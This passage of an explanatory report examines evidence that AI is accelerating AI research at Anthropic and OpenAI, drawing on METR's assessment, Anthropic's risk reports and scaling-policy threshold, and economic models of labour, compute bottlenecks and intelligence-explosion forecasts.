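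According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The acceleration METR measured therefore comes mostly from people working with AI, which supports Paleka's view that making researchers faster is enough for a large gain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

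### An earlier doubling

Public data show that AI progress had already accelerated once, in 2024. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of its four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complicated curve only because it fits past data.

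On the three measures that showed acceleration, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. It also warns that companies used more reinforcement learning, their models began writing out their reasoning, and the models used more computing power when answering, all within a few months.

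The strongest criticism of METR's explanation is based on this earlier acceleration. In a comment added to the LessWrong page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the public Epoch Capabilities Index by company. The split shows that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models did not change pace that year. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and was about the same size.

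Each company has sped up only once, by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, nostalgebraist argues, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as they did originally. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale training of reasoning models a year later. That would mean its earlier pace was slow for a company of its standing, a possibility METR also raises.

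This explains the break in late 2025 at least as well as AI assistance does, and METR's view of that period is similar. The disagreement is about why the pace has stayed high. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate long after its break, so a lasting increase in the rate doesn't require help from AI. METR thinks AI is now the main cause, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

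More data could help distinguish between the two explanations. If reasoning training caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, its scores should keep rising along a roughly straight line. If AI caused most of it, the line should get steeper as the models improve, and OpenAI, which has already had its gain from reasoning models, should speed up a second time. dprkay guesses that Anthropic went from 1.5 to 2 times its old pace during 2026, which would support the AI explanation, but also warns that the whole pattern could be noise.

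Like the measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration, AECI covers tasks with checkable answers. METR says the link between these scores and broader real-world abilities is uncertain. The tests of research judgement support that caution, since models did far worse at judging untested proposals than at raising a score they could see. Whatever is driving the scores, Anthropic could be doubling its pace on the index while progressing more slowly on abilities the index doesn't measure.

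### Trusting what METR saw

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company's general approach is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and METR says they have to do so more than is ideal.

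Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. METR did give the redacted evidence a lot of weight, but it says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The METR team was not unanimous. The redacted evidence probably makes a substantial acceleration more likely than the benchmark scores alone do, but it doesn't seem to include a measurement that would settle the question.

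METR's conclusion is more credible than Anthropic's own figures because METR is independent and was willing to publish results that embarrassed the company, as it did in a second document released the same day.

### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI will speed up research and development dangerously. METR (2026) had agreed with the February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but had found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

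By August, Anthropic had released the public version of a new report, which stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer detecting improvements in the models.

The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the same document to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

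In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to certain precautions as its models become more capable, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

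1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the redacted version that Anthropic had already crossed it. She also infers that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress depends on more than their labour.

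The second condition is easy to meet because it requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR thinks AI is responsible for most of it and has ruled out faster growth in training compute. Even someone who found nostalgebraist's explanation more likely could accept that AI is a plausible cause.

The first condition is harder to judge. METR's central estimate of the speed-up is about two, but it applies to well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared the present with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace of 18 points a year instead of 15, for example, the threshold would be 36 points a year, well above the recent 29. Anthropic can also meet the condition by forecasting a doubling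 before it observes one, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's report.

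## How faster researchers translate into faster AI progress

AI can make researchers far faster at one task without speeding up AI progress much. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress, so some of the gain disappears at each stage. Forecasters estimate these losses with simple economic models. They also use the models to work backward from the speed-up METR found at Anthropic to how much faster its researchers must have become.

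### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law covers the loss within the researcher's own job. If a share *a* of the work becomes *g* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*g*)

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the time coding, so a ten-hour job involves four hours of coding and six hours of other work. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the four hours shrink to 24 minutes and the whole job takes 6.4 hours, which makes the researcher 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding became instant, the other six hours would remain, and the researcher would be only 1.67 times as fast.

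After the tenfold gain, coding takes up about 6% of the researcher's time, so an even better coding model could save little more. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its own researchers' effort. But AI can help with those tasks too. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. If AI made the other six hours in the example 1.5 times as fast, the job would take 4.4 hours and the overall speed-up would be 2.3, well above the limit for faster coding alone.

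### When code becomes cheap

People usually change their mix of work when code becomes much faster to write, but Amdahl's law assumes that the mix stays the same. A researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which is best, or write a program to search for errors that people used to look for by eye. The extra code replaces some of the slower work, so the speedup can exceed 1.67.

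How far it can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's note on Anthropic's code figures, gives a formula for a researcher who divides the time between coding and other work as productively as possible (^ means "to the power of"):

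overall speed-up = (*a* × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *a*))^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is zero, the overall speed-up follows Amdahl's law. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1.56 at σ = 0 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. As σ approaches 1, the factor approaches 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

Kwa applies the formula to Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. If they had spent half their time coding and kept the same mix of work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the mix changed, unless the extra lines are mostly padding. Kwa's results for several values of σ are:

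| σ | Gain per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The overall speed-up barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller gain in coding speed would produce the same amount.

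This result is partly luck, because the formula is least sensitive to σ when the amount of code has grown about 7.4-fold. The formula is much less informative for Anthropic's later figure of 45 times as much code, where it gives a speed-up of 3.7 at σ = 0.5, 6.7 at σ = 1 and 9.5 at σ = 1.5.

Kwa also assumes that a new line of code is as useful as an old one. METR's 2025 trial gives a rough estimate that AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing. If that is right, and AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, the eightfold figure implies a speed-up of only about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. However, Kwa's main estimates assume that AI helps only with code. Kwa settles on a speed-up of about 2.5 times for coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

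The models of AI progress require a figure for the value of what researchers produce, not for how fast they do their current tasks. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked about value and speed separately, defining value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

### Labour and experiment compute

A faster researcher still needs chips to find out whether an idea works. The simplest model of this has two inputs, research labour *L* and experiment compute *C*. Both equal 1 at the levels they would have reached without AI, so *L* = 10 means that AI has made every researcher ten times as fast. In the Cobb–Douglas form, named after the two economists who popularised it, the inputs multiply. If they matter equally:

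rate of algorithmic progress = *L*^0.5 × *C*^0.5

Doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress. If labour rises tenfold and compute doesn't change, the rate rises by a factor of √10 × √1, or about 3.2.

Algorithmic progress is only part of AI progress, because effective compute also depends on training compute. Suppose training compute and the gains from better algorithms each used to triple every year, so that algorithms drove half of all progress and effective compute grew ninefold. If algorithms now advance 3.2 times as fast while training compute keeps to its old pace, the overall rate is:

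0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1

Making every researcher ten times as fast therefore only about doubles the pace of AI progress.

The Cobb–Douglas form has no ceiling. With enough labour, progress can go as fast as anyone likes on a fixed stock of chips. Many sceptics reject this, and they prefer the constant-elasticity form, usually shortened to CES:

rate of algorithmic progress = (0.5 × *L*^ρ + 0.5 × *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

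Here σ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. With ten times the labour and the same compute, the labour term is 0.5 × 10^−1 = 0.05 and the compute term is 0.5. They add up to 0.55, so the rate is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With unlimited labour, the labour term shrinks to zero, so the rate can never exceed 1/0.5 = 2.

If σ is 0.8, ρ is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is 0.562, and half of that plus 0.5 is 0.781. Raising 0.781 to the power of −4 gives 2.7. With unlimited labour, 0.5^−4 gives a ceiling of 16. As σ approaches 1, the ceiling disappears and the CES form turns into Cobb–Douglas:

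| Labour uplift | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit |

The three columns are almost identical when researchers are twice as fast, so a company with a modest speedup could hardly tell from its own records which column applied to it. When researchers are a hundred times as fast, the columns differ by a factor of five.

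*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* treats the same question formally, asking whether compute would hold back progress even if AI multiplied the supply of intellectual labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of σ come mostly from other industries and imply ceilings from about 2 to 100. Forethought also warns that the CES form was not designed or tested for labour increases as large as full automation would bring. The ceiling is an assumption of the formula, and no one has observed AI research reaching it.

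### Cotra's calculation in reverse

Cotra runs this reasoning backwards from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled:

1. Since better algorithms are only part of progress, they must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. With equal weights and no extra compute, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore have risen by the square of the speed-up, which is between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9 times.
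3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift needed today is higher than it was when the acceleration began. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Growth in staff and chips used to make up for ideas getting harder to find. When progress is faster, ideas get harder to find more quickly, but hiring doesn't speed up, so AI has to make up the difference. If algorithms must advance 2.5 times as fast, and months of rapid progress have left ideas 25% harder to find than they would otherwise be, research input has to be 2.5 × 1.25 = 3.1 times as high. Squaring that gives a required labour uplift of 9.8, compared with 6.3 without the extra difficulty.

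Lifland and colleagues make the same point. They calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, and call this a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the equal-weights model, that productivity gain would speed up overall progress by only 15%.

### How much each assumption matters

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses the same kind of model with different constants. Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms. A fourfold labour uplift then speeds up algorithmic progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.15, and overall progress by about 1.75. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3. Greenblatt thinks labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat plausible. Leaving out the extra allowance for harder ideas, the labour uplift needed to double overall progress is:

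| Weight on labour | If algorithms drive half of progress | If algorithms drive two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 times | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.55 | 7.4 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 4.8 times | 3.7 times |

The weight on labour matters most. In April, Anthropic claimed that doubling progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported, which is consistent only with a weight below 0.3. Greenblatt doubts this claim and says the AI Futures Project's model would require about an eightfold uplift. Kwa's lower figure, about 3.5, is the uplift needed to double only algorithmic progress, rather than AI progress as a whole, because it leaves out the last step of Greenblatt's formula.

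The share of progress that comes from algorithms affects the table's results less, but it is very uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions behind estimates of algorithmic progress could change them by close to a factor of ten. Better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, part of the gain attributed to better algorithms depends on more chips, so speeding up researchers would do less for overall progress, and doubling it would take a larger uplift than the table suggests.

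The result is also very sensitive to the speed-up Cotra starts with. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. With equal weights and half of progress from algorithms, a speed-up of 1.3 requires a labour uplift of 2.6, while 3 requires 25. The 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI requires 5.8.

All these figures assume that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably didn't. Faster researchers have more ideas worth testing, so a company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Suppose AI uplift led Anthropic to double the compute it would otherwise have devoted to experiments. To triple algorithmic progress, labour would then need to rise only 4.5-fold instead of ninefold, because √4.5 × √2 = 3. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration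 falls below half, whereas METR guessed 80%.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't answer Tadepalli's argument, because experiments use a separate part of a company's chips. Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, though, and a company can't always get chips as quickly as it would like. How much of the acceleration to credit to AI rather than compute also depends partly on how one counts indirect effects. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, the extra compute was an indirect effect of AI. Tadepalli's correction still matters for estimating labour uplift, however one divides the credit.

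Replacing Cobb–Douglas with the CES form instead raises the estimate of the labour uplift needed. If algorithms drive half of progress, doubling the total means tripling algorithmic progress. At σ = 0.8, that takes a labour uplift of 14 instead of nine. At σ = 0.5, no labour uplift is enough, because algorithmic progress can't exceed twice its old rate. If METR's central estimate is right and AI labour caused most of the acceleration, compute can't limit progress as tightly as σ = 0.5 with equal weights implies. A true speed-up of 1.3 would still be consistent with σ = 0.5 and would take a labour uplift of four.

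Cotra notes that the estimate of ten is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. This is weak support, because slightly different constants would have given five or twenty, and the polls were a poor measure. Greenblatt guessed that the uplift from April's Claude Mythos Preview was only about 1.55, which speeds up overall progress by 18% in Greenblatt's model. If Cotra and Greenblatt are both right, labour uplift at Anthropic rose more than sixfold in about half a year. The models did improve a great deal over those months, but it seems at least as likely that one of the two estimates is wrong.

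### Ten times faster or ten times as many

Cotra compares a tenfold labour uplift to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to having ten times as many researchers. They think, read, type and talk ten times as fast. Greenblatt calls this kind of speedup "serial labour acceleration", and uses "parallel labour acceleration" for a company that gains more people with the same skills and knowledge as its current staff.

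One researcher working ten times as fast is worth more than ten ordinary researchers, because the fast one can do all their tasks one after another in the same time, while ten people can't always split up the fast one's work. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each of which takes an ordinary researcher a day of thinking and coding and depends on the result of the one before. Ignoring time on the chips, the fast researcher finishes in a day. Ten ordinary researchers still need ten days, because nobody can design the second experiment until the first is done. They could start ten different projects instead, but some would be worse ideas and others would duplicate one another.

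Larger teams also spend more time keeping everyone informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. The fast researcher remembers why an earlier test failed and doesn't have to explain it to anyone. Hiring also usually lowers the average skill, a problem Greenblatt deliberately leaves out of the definition.

Economists often allow for these losses by raising the number of workers to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, chosen only as an illustration, ten times as many researchers would accomplish as much as the original team working 3.2 times as fast. In the equal-weights model, that speedup gives 1.8 times the algorithmic progress and 1.4 times the overall progress. Making the original team ten times faster would give 2.1 times the overall progress, and the company would need 100 times as many researchers to match that.

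Cotra goes further and writes that Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people. Linch quotes a similar remark from Cotra about hiring every qualified person in the world. The claim is plausible for a company that already employs many of the best researchers, but it depends on how quickly the value of each extra person falls. With a power of 0.5, a company could still achieve the speed-up if it found 100 times as many equally good staff.

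The same difference makes it hard to infer labour uplift from the number of AI agents at work. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 standard workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agents running in parallel resemble extra staff whose work still has to fit together. Each agent may also finish its task much faster than a person would, which is closer to a real gain in speed. The number of agent hours isn't a good measure of either effect.

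Chips would still run at their usual speed however much faster researchers worked. To a researcher working ten times as fast, a 30-day training run would feel like 300 days. The researcher could plan other work or run smaller experiments while waiting, but would have to compete with equally fast colleagues for the computing power those experiments need.

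## Whether computing power and experiments limit the gain

If researchers work ten times as fast but have no more chips, they will come up with ideas faster than they can test them. Sceptics argue that this will limit the gain from automation, for three reasons. AI companies already keep their chips busy all the time, so quicker coding won't produce more experiments. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, so companies have to test them at close to full size. And AI workers run on chips too, so they take computing power away from experiments.

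Some sceptics add that if a shortage of programmers had been holding research back, companies with billions of dollars would have hired more. They conclude that AI short of general intelligence could at most double the pace of research.

Researchers at AI companies partly agree. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five of them, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They still guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. For the same 900-fold increase in labour, the previous section's equal-weights model gives a speedup of about 15 times, so most of their range implies a tighter limit than the model does. The scenario also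 supplied extra computing power to run the AI copies, so these estimates leave out the third part of the objection.

### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, using press reports of figures shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of the R&D spending, which assumes that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

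Two Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Using documents from the companies' share sales, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 22.6% of R&D computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

These figures show that research uses a great deal of computing, but not how much a company would gain from more of it. Economists can infer that roughly from spending: if a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's share of spending equals its weight in producing results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight in research is also a third, tripling algorithmic progress would take 27 times as much labour, compared with nine times as much if labour and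 computing had equal weights.

AI agents do take a growing share of the chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research computing used to run coding models inside the company grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, but it must have started at 1% or less. Suppose it rose from 0.1% to 10%, leaving experiments with about nine-tenths of their former chips. In the equal-weights model, that would slow algorithmic progress by 5%, which could be offset by making researchers 11% faster. If agents took half the chips, researchers would have to work twice as fast to offset the loss. So the third part of the objection is weak now, but it would become serious if companies ran agents on most of their research chips.

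### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. They collected estimates of staff numbers, wages, computing and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their basic equation is:

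ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The equation gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and computing can easily replace each other and there is no limit to what extra labour can achieve.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of frontier models. If ideas need testing at close to full size, the relevant input is the number of such tests a company can run, so they divided research compute by the compute used for training. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

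The same facts can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much computing per researcher. The company seems to substitute computing for researchers easily, and σ comes out at 2. But suppose frontier models also need 100 times as much computing as before. The company can then run only as many full-size tests per researcher as it used to, although each test costs ten times as much. Measured by full-size tests, σ is zero, because the company has not replaced any of the more expensive tests with labour.

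The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption itself fixes the number of full-size tests, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown casts doubt on the ratio, because it implies that most of what OpenAI called training was not final training runs.

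In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends on σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. An explosion is possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can happen only if improving the algorithms makes further improvements easier to find, a condition they consider implausible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive and offers no new estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Asking about ten times the researchers would work better, because the effect of doubling them hardly depends on σ.

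Without a reliable measurement, modellers have to assume an answer or avoid the question. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing, which rules out a software-only explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves limits on experiment compute to future research.

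Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole feedback loop. They roughly calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. They spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 over the 16 points gained since early 2025, which gives an average of 9% per point. If computing has half the weight, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles total research effort, and the average falls to about 4% per point. Both averages are below 15%, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

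### Improvements that need scale

The second part of the objection, that ideas need testing at scale, has better evidence. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of this gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements had less than a twofold effect. Even after adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

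Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets gives 352-fold. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the doublings in the 3,360-fold total that the researchers could reconstruct.

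The 2023 figures are a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study also included no experiments on training data and left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. But if the pattern is right, a company with a fixed stock of chips would benefit little from some algorithms until it could train larger models. Its researchers would also struggle to recognise the best ideas, because these might look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small tests.

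Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but improving it further does nothing until the company gets more chips.

They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because companies kept scaling up, which made such algorithms the most useful to look for. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at their current scale. Frontier companies already work at a very large scale, so another idea like the transformer could produce gains on their existing chips, provided someone recognised it.

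### Making the same chips go further

Faster researchers can partly make up for scarce chips by using them better, most obviously by running smaller experiments. Suppose a team has 100 ideas and a full-size test of each uses one unit of computing power, so testing them all would use 100 units. If the team instead tests every idea at a hundredth of the size and then gives the best ten a full-size test, it uses 11 units, about a ninth as much. If the small tests miss half of the good ideas, the computing power used per good idea found falls only about 4.5-fold.

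But companies already work this way. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so AI should let researchers run many more of them. In the example, though, the full-size tests use ten of the 11 units, so AI would save much more by getting better at predicting from small tests which ideas will work at scale. Whitfill and Wu similarly argue that a fixed ability to learn from small experiments reduces the resources that research needs, but that removing a bottleneck would require this ability to keep improving.

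Choosing better experiments could save more computing power. One interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value. If a tenth of a team's experiments produced half of what it learned, a team that could pick out those experiments in advance would learn five times as much per chip. Another interviewee replied that many researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could choose. The best measurement so far is TasteVal's compute multiplier of 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, on short tasks with a visible score.

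AI has also begun to make the code more efficient. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the model improved kernels in ways that cut the cost of serving users by 20%, so the same chips can do 1.25 times as much. GPT-5.6 also improved a small helper model that predicts the next few words for the main model to check, making text generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, chips go about 1.4 times as far. These savings apply to running models rather than training them, but reinforcement learning and AI workers both require running models a lot.

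Chips can be busy without doing much useful calculation. Denain and Wu assume that the main part of training uses only 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical peak, so perfect code could improve on this by a factor of three to seven at most. There may be more to gain in experiments, which they note usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. These inefficiencies weaken the claim that companies already use their chips fully.

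Eliminating bugs would save little computing power, because researchers usually find coding errors in small tests rather than large runs. If bugs ruined a fifth of all experiment computing, removing them would let the same chips do 1.25 times as much useful work. One interviewee expected a much larger gain if "bugs" included experiments that addressed the wrong question, but avoiding those takes research judgement.

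AI can also watch experiments constantly and stop the failures early. If half of all experiments fail and AI could stop each failure a quarter of the way through, the team would use 62.5% as much computing power, so it could run 1.6 times as many experiments on the same chips. The risk is that AI would also stop some ideas that start slowly but would have overtaken the others later.

These gains overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. For example, a team that chooses better experiments has fewer failures to stop early. Gundlach and colleagues found the same with algorithms, where multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement but together they gave only 7.9-fold. The savings could easily support a few-fold gain, but not an unlimited one, because most of them have a ceiling. Code can't run faster than the chip allows, and a team can't stop more failures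 than it starts.

Better algorithms might avoid this ceiling. Eth and Davidson argue that such algorithms improve models and also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But the company will also use the method to train a better frontier model. If experiments have to use models that are a fixed fraction of the frontier model's size, the number of experiments stays the same. The argument therefore depends on whether researchers can keep learning from models well below the frontier.

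### Davidson's reading of the doubling

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled tests the objection. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), posted on 12 November, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. A shortage of computing power would weaken the second link.

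On a strong bottleneck view, speeding up research labour does little unless computing power also grows faster. Yet according to METR, Anthropic's progress doubled mainly because AI increased its research labour, without faster growth in training compute. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strong bottleneck views some economists have held. A limit could still take effect later, and Davidson has always considered that kind the most plausible.

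Scale-dependent algorithms also remain a possible obstacle, because a company whose training runs are still growing can keep finding improvements that work only at new scales. Davidson takes METR's failure to find any bottleneck ahead as evidence against this, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. However, readers cannot check the redacted analysis.

"Rules out" is a little too strong. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments, labour did not produce the whole gain. And if nostalgebraist is right that reasoning models caused most of the speed-up, the speed-up is weak evidence about whether labour can replace computing power. Davidson accepts that this is possible, but points out that some link in the loop must then be stronger than expected, most likely the third.

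The prediction that AI short of general intelligence could at most double the pace of research is now close to failing. METR's central estimate of the speed-up is already about twofold, and people still direct the research at Anthropic. The prediction can hold only if the true figure is lower or the speed-up stops roughly where it is.

The limit would come later if σ is 0.8. Making researchers ten times as fast would then raise algorithmic progress to 2.7 times its old rate, and another tenfold speedup would only double that. The stock of chips is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D computing budget for 2025 at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion the year before. More chips would relax the limit, although larger frontier models would use up some of the gain because full-size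 tests would take more computing power.

Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. Timelines could therefore be short even if limited computing power prevented an intelligence explosion.

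## Whether automated AI research would lead to AI that can do everything else

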